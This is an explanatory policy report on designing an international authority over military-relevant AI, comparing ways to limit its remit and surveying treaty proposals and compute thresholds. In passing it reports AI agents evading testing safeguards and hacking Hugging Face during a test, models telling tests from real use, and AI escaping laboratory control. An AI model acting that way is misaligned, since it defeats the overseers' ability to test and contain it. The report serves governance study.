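# An International Authority over Military-Relevant AI, and Whether Its Remit Can Be Limited to Military Use

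## What would an international authority over military-relevant AI do?

An international authority over military-relevant AI would be a body that states set up by agreement and give legal power over such AI. Military-relevant AI means AI that armed forces use, or AI that could give a state or a group a weapon or a decisive military advantage. These two categories overlap only partly. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UN's disarmament research institute, counts supply chains, maintenance forecasts and training simulations among the military uses of AI, along with command, intelligence and drones. Software that predicts when an army truck will need new brakes is in military use but gives nobody a weapon or a decisive advantage. A model that no army uses may still be good enough at finding security flaws to help someone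 break into a power company's network.

An authority's remit is the set of subjects and activities over which it has legal power. Civil governance falls outside this remit. It covers the rules and institutions for AI outside defence, such as product safety law, consumer protection and technical standards. The difficult question is whether states could limit such a body's power to weapons-relevant work.

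No such authority exists as of late 2026. The nearest thing to an official request for one is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which 22 political leaders signed in September. In it, they ask UN member states only to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification (the means by which parties to an agreement check that others keep it) and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the statement does not create an agency or set thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that two months later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on states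 to develop a framework for managing AI risk within a year, with "independent and credible oversight".

The UN already discusses AI in several forums, and it largely keeps military and civil matters apart. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation described these forums to Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*. Talks on autonomous weapons began in Geneva in 2014, under a treaty on particularly inhumane weapons. The Human Rights Council took up privacy, surveillance and bias, and UNESCO followed in 2021 with an ethics framework. None of these forums can send an inspector to a company. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion column in The Indian Express, calls the whole international layer of AI governance "vocabulary without obligation".

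### Models, chips and data centres

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of task, and a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, explains how developers make them. A model is a network of connected units, and each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. During training, the developer feeds the network examples, such as text, images and computer code, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. Nobody writes the model's abilities in by hand, which is one reason developers cannot always predict what a new model will be able to do.

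Training has two main stages. Pre-training gives the model its broad knowledge and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the model for particular kinds of work, using less computing power but a good deal of human labour. Using the trained model is called inference. Someone types a question, and the model computes an answer from weights that training has already fixed.

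The chips sit in data centres, buildings with enough electricity and cooling to run them by the thousand. Analysts measure a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. The largest runs likely passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary. A chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would take about 3,200 years to do that many, while 50,000 such chips running nonstop would take a little over three weeks. Work on this scale is hard to hide, so many people who want to control AI look first at chips and data centres.

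Inference, or running a trained model, is much harder to track than training. One answer takes very little computing compared with a training run, and anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. The newest models also give better answers when they compute for longer, so what a model can do depends partly on how much computing its user is willing to pay for. Developers can also use distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, to get much of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. Longer inference and distillation both weaken controls that apply only to large training runs.

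A model is also only one part of the product a customer uses. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and software that screens content. A developer could sell the public a system with strict filters and sell an army the same model with none.

A general-purpose model is dual-use, meaning it serves both civil and military purposes, often with the same skill. A programmer must find a security flaw to repair it, and finding it is also the first step in breaking in. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from such tools. Filters can block some harmful requests, but removing the skill altogether would also take it away from people who use it to defend themselves.

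### The powers such a body could hold

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, sorted the things that international bodies could do about AI, from safety research to the control of chips. For a body whose business is dangerous AI, their list and the history of older agencies suggest five functions:

- Setting standards: the body writes common rules, for instance on how developers must test a model before release, and governments apply them.
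- Licensing: a developer needs the body's permission before it trains, releases or runs certain models.
- Inspecting: the body's staff visit sites, read records and test models to see whether developers and governments keep the rules.
- Owning facilities: the body itself runs the most dangerous installations, so that no state or company has to.
- Enforcing: the body, or states acting on its findings, penalise a breach by withdrawing a licence, cutting off the supply of chips or imposing sanctions.

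Existing and proposed agencies combine these functions differently. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards in 19 technical annexes to a treaty and leaves enforcement to national regulators, according to [Re]Group Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, from the UN Foundation's newsletter. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities. After the Second World War, American officials proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would have held the dangerous technology itself, but states never created it.

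The limits of the authority's remit matter more if it can inspect or license than if it only sets standards. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that two standards organisations, ISO and IEC, already run a joint subcommittee on AI. The subcommittee does not inspect companies. An inspectorate with too broad a remit could read trade secrets and customers' data, and a licensing body could keep a medical product off the market for non-medical reasons. Ho and colleagues list "maintaining appropriate scope" among the main challenges for a body that sets rules and monitors compliance, and they warn that control over chips and other inputs carries significant trade-offs because the technology is so general. OpenAI's leaders have proposed an authority with powers to inspect, audit and restrict deployment, but would keep it out of "issues that should be left to individual countries",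 as quoted in [Re]Group Playbook. To achieve that aim, a treaty would still need a rule setting the limits of inspections.

### Four ways of drawing the line

Drafters could limit the authority's remit by actor (armed forces), purpose (weapons use), capability (what a system can do) or input (chips and computing power). Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^26 operations in a rented data centre to train a model that writes software. Banks and hospitals use the model to build their programs and to find security flaws in them before criminals do. The company has also licensed it to an army. Whether the authority may inspect the company depends on which limit the drafters chose.

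If the remit covers armed forces, it may not. Inspectors could go to the army and look at how soldiers use their copy, but the developer is a civilian firm and its offices are out of bounds. No other rule protects civil work so well, at least on paper. It also misses a great deal, since the company could sell the same model to a spy agency. Rosen (2024), in *How to Make Military AI Governance More Robust*, finds this gap in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text that more than 50 countries have endorsed. Its commitments apply to military organisations, so an agency outside them, such as the CIA or Mossad, has no duty under it even when it uses AI to pick targets. Drafters could add the armed forces' suppliers to the remit. The answer for the company would then change to yes, and it would change for every firm that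 sells the army office software too. (States also differ over what counts as military work, since some of them give their armies police and border duties.)

Under a limit by purpose, whether a company falls within the remit depends on what the army does with its model. If soldiers use it to maintain a database of spare parts, the company stays outside. If they use it to find a way into an enemy's air-defence network, the company's work on that project comes inside, but its business with banks does not. This is probably closest to what most people mean by controlling weapons and leaving the rest alone, and Rosen likewise argues that the effects of AI, and the law that governs it, depend on use. Such a limit is hard to enforce, because an inspector would need to know the purpose before she had the right to enter, and she might be able to learn it only by entering. Rosen thinks it virtually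 impossible to verify whether armed forces have used AI tools in war, because the AI need not alter a weapon's physical signature. The problem is arguably worse with software, because a request to find the flaws in a program reads the same whether a repair team or an attack team typed it.

Under a limit by capability, the authority's right to inspect depends on what a model can do, regardless of whether the army uses it. Testers would run a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do a specified harmful thing, such as carry out a network attack. If the company's model reaches the threshold, the authority may inspect the company, even if the army cancels its licence the next day. This closes the gap that a limit by actor leaves open, but banks and hospitals depend on the same model, so anything the authority does to it also affects them.

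In 2026, a US government security measure aimed at some users of commercial AI models cut off all of them. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to Persuasion's opinion piece *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. In June, the government directed the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* An international body might act more carefully, or more slowly.

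The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that capability tests before release do not reliably predict what a model will do in practice, and that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before. A model could therefore test below a capability threshold but exceed it once customers are using it.

Computing power is easier to measure, and a limit based on it gives inspectors the right to examine the training run and little else. Say the treaty covers every run above 10^26 operations. The company's run was twice that size, so inspectors may check how many chips it used, for how long, and whether it declared them. Since the company rents its chips, they would probably visit the data centre's owner first. They would have no right to ask what the model does or who buys it. But computing power is only a stand-in for danger. The treaty would cover a run of the same size that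 produced a model for making films, but not a small model distilled from the company's that kept much of its skill at finding flaws.

Drafters can combine these tests, and the breadth of the remit then depends largely on whether they join them with *and* or *or*. A remit over models that armed forces use *and* that pass a capability threshold is narrow, and a company can leave it by dropping one customer, the military. If drafters use *or* instead, the remit covers every highly capable model and every maintenance program in every army. The ordinary two-part definition of military-relevant AI creates this wider remit.

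An authority could also apply the tests in sequence. The Indian Express column proposes testing systems before release if they cross agreed capability thresholds. Only the most capable systems would also face inspections modelled on the atomic agency's, which would monitor computing power. This would exempt most civil AI. But neither step depends on whether an army is involved or anyone intends to build a weapon, so in practice the authority would oversee the most capable models whatever their use.

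## Which international bodies have been proposed to control dangerous AI?

### What governments have signed

In the call that the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September 2026, 22 leaders ask companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. Only their request to UN members concerns a new institution. As the request is worded, a model that crosses a capability threshold would lead only to a meeting of states. The power to "enable verification" could mean anything from publishing test methods to sending inspectors, and the signatories leave that to negotiators.

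The signatories were reacting to events in civilian companies, citing AI systems that recently got around testing safeguards and gained access to real systems. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) gives an example from that summer, when AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that OpenAI was running. An authority limited to armed forces could not have investigated this, and one limited to weapons work probably could not have either, unless its inspectors counted a test of hacking skill as weapons work.

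Counts of the signatories differ. Aguirre's statement gives 22 countries, but the list on the Finnish page at launch has 22 people from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. The leaders' text does not mention armed forces. The leaders want AI "developed and used in line with international law", which includes the law of war, but they do not exempt military models or single them out. On a literal reading, a capability threshold would apply to a defence ministry's model as well as a bank's.

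Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk. He welcomed the leaders' concern but asked for stronger action. He wants every country to require a license before an AI system is developed and another before it is released, and to bar any company that cannot meet basic safety requirements from its market. He also wants a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. National governments would hold all these powers, so his plan needs no international body.

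Seven weeks after the September call, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many by video. Governments and companies signed the resulting Paris Call. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits the signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to loss of control and to misuse in cyberattacks and in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields. They will publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers promise to disclose what their models can do and to keep a means of shutting them down, even during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

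The official lists of signatories to the Paris call differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A day later, Government.nl added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but left out one company, Sakana AI. The Canadian list was still open to new endorsements, which probably explains the three extra governments. ABC Color, a newspaper, reports that all three took part in the meeting. France and Britain, which were not on the September list, have signed the Paris text. According to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed, although the US Treasury secretary joined the discussions.

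The wording also differs slightly. In the Dutch text, and in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), participants agree they urgently need results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Canadian text has the same sentence without "verification". This may be just a late edit, but states would need an international body for verification more than for anything else on that list.

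The Paris Call creates no institution and sets no threshold. Oversight stays with "competent national authorities", and the signatories go only as far as "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the text lacks means of enforcement. The text mentions weapons only as something a malicious user might build with a model's help, and it does not mention armed forces. The shutdown promise covers "model operations within [the developers'] control", so it would presumably not apply to a copy that an army runs on its own computers.

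### Inspection and audits

The detailed designs come from companies, researchers and campaigners, and go much further than the two calls. *Governance of superintelligence*, published in May 2023 by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that could inspect, audit and restrict AI projects above some threshold of capability or computing power. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) notes that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, also supported an agency like the IAEA that year.

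OpenAI's leaders would leave some issues to individual countries, such as what an AI may say. But a government that wanted to keep inspectors away from its army's models could claim the same exception, since defence is among the issues that belong most firmly to individual countries.

*International Agreements on AI Safety*, a 2025 paper that also reviews earlier proposals, sets out a fuller design for audits, called a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Countries would regulate all AI development above a threshold of computing power. For development above that threshold, auditors would examine the models themselves and the developer's information security and risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models, would oversee the audits in place of a central inspectorate, and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

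*New AI safety treaty paper out*, a post announcing the paper, is plainer about armed forces than most proposals. It says the treaty would "ideally" apply to private and public developers and to models "for civilian or military use". The word "ideally" suggests that the proposers expect resistance and might accept a civilian treaty if they could get nothing better. An army would find the audits harder to accept than a company would. An audit of information security in a military laboratory would show outsiders how the army protects its secrets, and a pause could stop a defence project on the judgement of institutes run by other governments.

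### A single laboratory for advanced AI

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose letting one international institution develop advanced AI and banning everyone else from doing so. They think audits come too late because a model's abilities can improve rapidly during training, so an authority must be able to stop the work before the model is finished. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which has no agreed definition but usually means AI that outperforms people at most kinds of valuable work.

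The ban would depend on computing power, with a suggested limit of 10^24 operations for any training run outside the consortium. Each member state would order the cloud-computing companies on its territory to block larger runs. According to the proposal, this would need no new monitoring, because these companies already track how much computing their customers use. Members would check on one another, keep a directory of advanced chips, and refuse to sell chips, chip designs or chip-making equipment to countries that stayed outside or broke the rules. In an alternative version with two thresholds, national regulators would monitor and audit runs above the lower limit and prohibit runs above the higher one.

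The laboratory is meant to be among the most secure places on Earth. Its computers would not be connected to the internet, and its scientists would accept background checks, monitoring of their private lives, and prison if they leaked secrets. They could not do similar work after leaving. The consortium would begin with systems about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and try to make them safer before building anything stronger. It would first produce narrow scientific tools, for example in medicine, and share them among all its members.

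*Taking control* (2023), a policy paper on the same consortium, gives it the further task of preventing others from developing advanced AI illegally. In Hausenloy and colleagues' version, member states do most of that work. If the consortium did it, it would be policing its own monopoly and would have an interest in interpreting its remit broadly.

Hausenloy and colleagues expect most civil AI, such as medical imaging and fraud detection, to continue as before. That holds only for narrow systems. The software company in the earlier example, which sells one model to banks, hospitals and an army, used 2 × 10^26 operations to train it. That is 200 times the suggested limit, so the company could not have trained the model even without the army contract.

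The paper mentions armed forces only when citing the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Its proposed ban on training AI above the limit would apply to armies because it applies to everyone, but an army could still train any AI below the limit, including software that picks targets. Under the plan, member states would eventually deploy the consortium's own general-purpose systems, which would be above the limit, and share the profits. The paper does not specify whether members' armed forces could use these systems. This is a serious gap, because the consortium would own the most capable AI in the world and its members would include rival military powers.

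Some supporters of a ban object to the consortium. In *A few comments on the proposed treaty*, a commenter on the discussion site LessWrong opposes exempting anyone from a limit on computing power. The case for a limit is that nobody knows how to build powerful AI systems safely. If that is true, the commenter argues, it does not matter whether "OpenAI or the US military or some international organization" builds one, because the system could escape control in any of their laboratories.

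### Bans above a computing limit

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* contains a draft treaty that would impose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The draft takes some of its principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons and the Chemical Weapons Convention. In one clause, each state would promise to negotiate in good faith on ending an AI arms race and preventing future ones. This promise would not itself limit what armed forces may do with AI. *A few comments on the proposed treaty*, a response to the draft, asks what the promise might entail.

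*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, has three phases. The first is a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models, according to *Local detours on a narrow path*, a commentary on the plan. The later phases cover international coordination and, eventually, building powerful AI safely. During the moratorium, authorities could call on a developer or its computing provider to shut down a model in an emergency. A reader of *A Narrow Path* points out that these companies might hesitate, because a shutdown would be expensive and painful for them. The reader suggests letting the regulator shut models down directly and letting companies sue if it does so needlessly. That would probably be faster, but it would also let an authority created for emergencies turn off services that ordinary businesses depend on, and those businesses could only ask for compensation afterwards.

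The most exact of these designs comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superintelligence to be catastrophic if companies build it with today's methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, include draft treaty articles with numerical limits:

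- A developer may carry out a training run below 10^22 operations without permission or monitoring.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the developer needs approval, accepts monitoring and may use only training techniques on an approved list.
- Above 10^24 operations, the treaty bans the run.
- For further training of a model that already exists, the ban starts at 10^23 operations.
- Nobody may keep chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, outside a monitored facility.

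Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule on chips would affect many universities and medium-sized companies. The number fits the limits on training, because sixteen chips running at full speed would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Someone who hid a cluster of that size could do a small training run without permission, but a banned one would take years.

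These limits are far below current practice. The largest training runs of 2025 probably used more than a hundred times the compute at which the ban starts. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, used roughly four and five times the permitted amount. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models. They would stop new training early because once someone has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm, an authority would have to control inference too, which means checking what people do with the model.

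An executive council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement. A technical body would approve training runs and keep the list of permitted techniques. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the chips and would begin by checking whether the chips were training a model or only running one. Both countries would also use their own satellites and intelligence services to look for hidden chips. If a state broke the rules or stayed outside the agreement, members could begin with diplomacy and sanctions, then turn to other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" development.

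The draft also restricts research, because better methods would undermine the limits on computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need permission. The draft would therefore have states prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, so officials could interview them. They want the restrictions to be narrow and exempt safe applications such as self-driving cars, but the authority's remit would still cover what scientists may study as well as data centres.

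In one of the draft's definitions, Scher and colleagues use a presumption to avoid the problem of proving purpose. If a developer breaks the training limits without authorisation, the work "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The inspector has to show how much computing the developer used, but not what the developer wanted. This is reasonable for superintelligence, because Scher and colleagues expect it to be built through very large training runs. It would be much less reasonable for weapons, because an inspector can learn almost nothing from a large run about whether the developer is working on one. A treaty that presumed large runs were meant for weapons would treat most leading AI companies as arms makers.

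The ban would also apply to governments. Under the first article, each state party "does not develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" superintelligence. On its face, that includes the state's armed forces. The paper defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. By that definition it is a weapon whoever builds it, and it would give its owner a decisive military advantage if the owner could control it, which the paper describes as doubtful. So the draft covers military-relevant AI in the sense of AI that could serve as a weapon, but it does so by limiting computing power, and the limits apply to film studios as well as air forces.

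Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead in AI, that inspections might leak sensitive information, and that a government could misuse the tracking of chips and researchers to control its own people. They suggest narrow powers, shared control between countries and openness as protections. They also accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and propose starting with measures to build confidence between states.

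### Armed forces in the proposals

Most of these detailed designs are motivated more by the risk of losing control of an AI system than by its military use. For that risk, it hardly matters whether the system's owner is military or civilian. Scher and colleagues do list cyberattacks, new biological weapons and technologies that tempt states to strike first among the risks that a halt would reduce, but they treat this as a side benefit of a ban that they justify on other grounds.

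A military remit also fits poorly with when these bodies would act. An authority that acts before or during training deals with a model that has no users yet. It can measure the computing power and ask about the developer's plans, but a plan to sell the model to banks does not stop an army from buying it later. Limiting the authority to military actors would work at this stage only if an army had ordered the training run. Otherwise, an authority confined to military use would have to wait until someone used the model, which Hausenloy and colleagues think might be too late to prevent the harm.

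That argument is weaker for people who mainly fear deliberate attacks. Someone has to decide to use a model as a weapon, and an authority might be able to prevent that after training, for example by restricting access to the model. The case for limiting the remit to weapons work therefore depends partly on which danger the authority is meant to address. Such a remit could be a sensible answer to misuse but do little about an AI system that escapes from a civilian company's test.

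Efforts to control weapons alone have proceeded separately. The think tank that Aguirre leads co-sponsored a forum in New York in September 2026 at which ministers and UN officials called for talks to begin that November on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Such a treaty would cover a type of weapon and not need to set a limit on training. In contrast, one group of researchers has proposed an International AI Organization for civilian AI only.

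| Proposal | What the body could do | What triggers its power | Armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call published by the President of the Republic of Finland | Set standards, enable verification, convene states | A model crosses a capability threshold, which states have yet to define | No mention |
| Paris Call, as published by Government.nl | No new body; signatories share test results and incident reports | No trigger | No mention |
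| OpenAI's leaders, 2023 | Inspect, require audits, restrict deployment | A threshold of capability or computing power | Unclear; some issues stay with individual countries |
| *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Oversee audits, pause development | Computing power for audits; unacceptable risk for a pause | Ideally covers military models too |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Develop advanced AI as the only lawful developer | Training above 10^24 operations | No separate rule; the ban applies to everyone |
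| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | Global moratorium on dangerous development | A cap on computing power | States promise to negotiate an end to the AI arms race |
| Scher and colleagues | Approve and monitor training, inspect chips, restrict research | Monitoring from 10^22 operations, a ban above 10^24; chips beyond 16 H100s | The ban binds states themselves, and so on its face their armies |

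## Why separate military control from civil governance?

Most of the detailed designs for an international authority would put armies and companies under the same limits. The alternative is to have two systems, with strict international control over weapons and ordinary rules for everything else. The argument for this has four premises:

- States may give up some control over weapons, because weapons threaten all of them, but they will not give up control over their economies.
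- A body with compulsory powers over all AI would have power over commerce and speech.
- Inspecting weapons work requires secrecy, while setting standards requires openness.
- Civil users would lose many of AI's benefits if every use needed a security licence.

Different people hold different premises, and some accept one of them but reject the conclusion.

### Weapons and economies

The US government comes closest to the view that states can cooperate on shared dangers but will keep control of their economies. In September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI and would not stifle its growth. Yet his government and China had already discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council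 of security risks*. Such a system would be much weaker than an international authority, because neither country would give up any control by joining it.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar distinction at a Security Council meeting on 23 September. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he proposed narrow agreements that all countries can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. That ban is probably the easiest to agree on, because no government wants a terrorist group to have such a weapon.

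Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) argue in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that arms control is slow and often fails, while states have accepted international rules for civil industries such as aviation and shipping for decades. Events since then give them some support. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) record in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that the United States voted in December 2025 against a UN resolution that arranged three days of informal talks on military AI.

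The premise works best for weapons that states want to keep from others. Trager and colleagues note that the nuclear powers share an interest in stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and that the leading AI powers likewise want to stop smaller actors from threatening them with AI. States would willingly join an authority based on that interest, but they would be much less willing to let it inspect their own armies.

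### Commerce and speech

The United States has also argued that a global authority would have too much power over civil life. According to Bruun and colleagues, it said in a Security Council debate in September 2025 that centralised control of AI would stifle innovation and help authoritarian governments use the technology. People now use AI models to write, search for information and run businesses, so a body that could refuse to license a model could affect what people read and which companies survive.

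Trager and colleagues take this danger seriously, although they want a global body. They say that societies have different values, which national policy should express. Their example is privacy, on which the EU, the United States and China already have different rules. They would limit international rules to minimum standards on risks that all states share, and design the governing board to make it hard for anyone to use the body for political ends outside its mandate.

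Their answer shows that this premise does not require separating military from civil AI. The premise is an argument against broad compulsory powers. Drafters could avoid those by giving a civil body very few powers, and they could still end up granting them to a military body. For example, an authority that could enter any data centre to look for weapons work would have a good deal of power over commerce, even if its founding treaty mentioned only weapons.

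### Secrecy and openness

According to Trager and colleagues, a small number of companies have most of the expertise needed to write AI standards, so an international standards body would have to consult them constantly, along with regulators and academics. But an inspector who studies how a leading model was built may learn things that would help a rival build one.

After inspectors found secret nuclear sites in Iraq following the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA decided to use information from national intelligence services, which feared exposing their sources. To protect those sources, the agency had its staff sign nondisclosure agreements, allowed only a few to see the material and punished leaks. Governments could also brief the director general in private. A standards body could hardly work this way, because companies and regulators need to know the reasons for a rule to apply it well or suggest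 improvements.

This is a good reason to keep inspectors and standard-setters in different offices, but civil regulation can also require secrecy. For example, a civil regulator setting a threshold for training compute has to know how much developers can achieve with a given amount of computing. If a company finds a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computing, neither the company nor its government will want to tell an international body. Trager and colleagues think that standards for detecting bias could be written openly, while some public safety standards would depend on commercial secrets. They expect the IAEA's methods to reduce the problem but not solve it.

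### Licences and civil benefits

A security licence could get in the way of civil work, as Amodei's speech to the Security Council shows. He gave biological weapons as an example of AI's risks, and for its benefits he described a molecular machine, announced by Anthropic, that he said might be a new gene-editing mechanism with uses in gene therapy. An official checking AI-assisted biology for weapons work would have to look at research on both, and the delay would not help patients waiting for the therapy.

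Trump holds a broad version of this premise, since he wants to encourage AI and not "rein it in". At the same Security Council meeting, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for licensing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).

The premise is about a licence for every use, but the main proposals would license large training runs and the companies that carry them out. Trager and colleagues say that a carefully designed limit on computing power would affect only the leading AI firms, not start-ups. That is fair for the licensing itself, but withdrawing a firm's licence would also affect its customers, as the US order to Anthropic did in June 2026.

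### An organisation for civilian AI only

The argument for separation implies that states should set up a strong authority over weapons and keep it out of civil life. So far they have mostly done the reverse, creating or discussing bodies and laws for civil AI that leave out the military. Trager and colleagues have the most developed design of this kind. Two of their twelve co-authors worked at Microsoft, a company the design would regulate, though the paper does not represent their employers' views.

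The proposed International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify whether each country's regulatory system meets them, rather than certifying companies or individual models. To pass, a country would need to put the standards into its own law and show that its regulators can enforce them. This approach is partly based on the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering, which checks both that a country's rules exist and that they achieve 11 defined results.

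For frontier models, the standards could require each country to issue three kinds of licence:

- A developer would need a licence to train and release any model above a certain amount of training compute, for example 10^24 operations. Before training, it would tell the regulator about its methods, data and hardware, and the developer or an outside tester would assess the risks.
- The company itself would need a licence if it trained models above a certain size. It would have to show that its systems are secure and that it has followed the rules in the past.
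- A data centre would need a licence above a certain capacity, for example 1,000 advanced chips. It would account for every chip it bought, refuse to serve unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models.

The suggested threshold of 10^24 operations is the same as the one above which Hausenloy and colleagues would ban training outside their international laboratory, but here a developer could exceed it with permission. The software company in the earlier example, whose model is far above the threshold, could therefore keep operating if it obtained the licences. Its own government would inspect it. The organisation would send staff to companies only when a government asked, an option that might suit countries that cannot afford an expert regulator.

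Trade restrictions would enforce the system. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, such as a car with driving software made in one. They could also refuse to sell advanced chips to uncertified countries. Aviation already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits countries' safety oversight, and if the American regulator finds that a country falls short of the international standards, it can stop that country's airlines from operating in the United States.

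Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade bans a condition of certification. Enforcing an agreement usually takes political effort, and each government would like the others to make it. Under this rule, the bans would already be in every member's law, so a government would have to make an effort *not* to enforce them. But the system depends on a few large markets. If one of them left, others might follow, and the agreement could become voluntary again or collapse. This is a serious problem in 2026 because the United States, which has most of the leading developers, opposes any global regulatory body.

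Their evidence that such systems work is mixed. They cite a study that found treaties with a trade component much more likely to have their intended effects. Countries' compliance with the recommendations of the money-laundering task force rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, although it is hard to tell whether money laundering fell. They also cite the fall in aviation accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew several thousandfold, but better aircraft must explain much of that improvement.

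The plan's legal basis also makes the division between civil and security matters less clear. Trager and colleagues rely first on world trade law's provision for restricting trade to protect life and health. They also rely on an exception that lets a state do whatever "it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". A government that used this exception to defend a ban on civil products would be claiming that civil AI is a security matter.

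### Why the plan leaves out armies

Trager and colleagues give three reasons for regulating civilian AI first. Private companies build most of the leading models, whereas nuclear weapons began in state programmes. In 2022, American companies invested about $47 billion in AI and the US government about $3 billion. Civilian regulation also seemed feasible, because governments in all the leading AI states were already discussing it. Finally, Trager and colleagues did not want the difficulties of arms control to delay civilian regulation. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the plan, Trager, Kreps and Harack add that they expect military and intelligence systems to need "a distinct regulatory approach".

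These reasons are mainly about timing. Trager and colleagues say that regulating military AI is also urgent and want states to work on it in parallel, so they would presumably welcome a military authority if states could agree on one. They do not argue that such an authority would threaten civil life.

Their paper gives two tests for whether AI is civilian, and a treaty would have to choose between them. Their definition of civilian AI covers all AI except what someone builds "under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes" such as military or intelligence work. The software company's model would therefore be civilian even after an army buys it, because no army ordered it. But elsewhere they say that the distinction depends on the context in which people apply the technology, which would make the same model civilian in a bank and military in an army. The organisation's powers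 over the company would depend on which test the treaty used.

### Defence exclusions in European law

European law already exempts military AI from some civil rules. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets safety and transparency rules for AI on the European market. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the seller or user is a ministry or a private contractor. The EU had little choice, because its treaties leave national security to member states. Because of the word "exclusively", the Act still applies to a system sold for both civil and military use.

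The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its own convention on AI for signature in 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence entirely, as does the organisation's founding statute. States also need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law.

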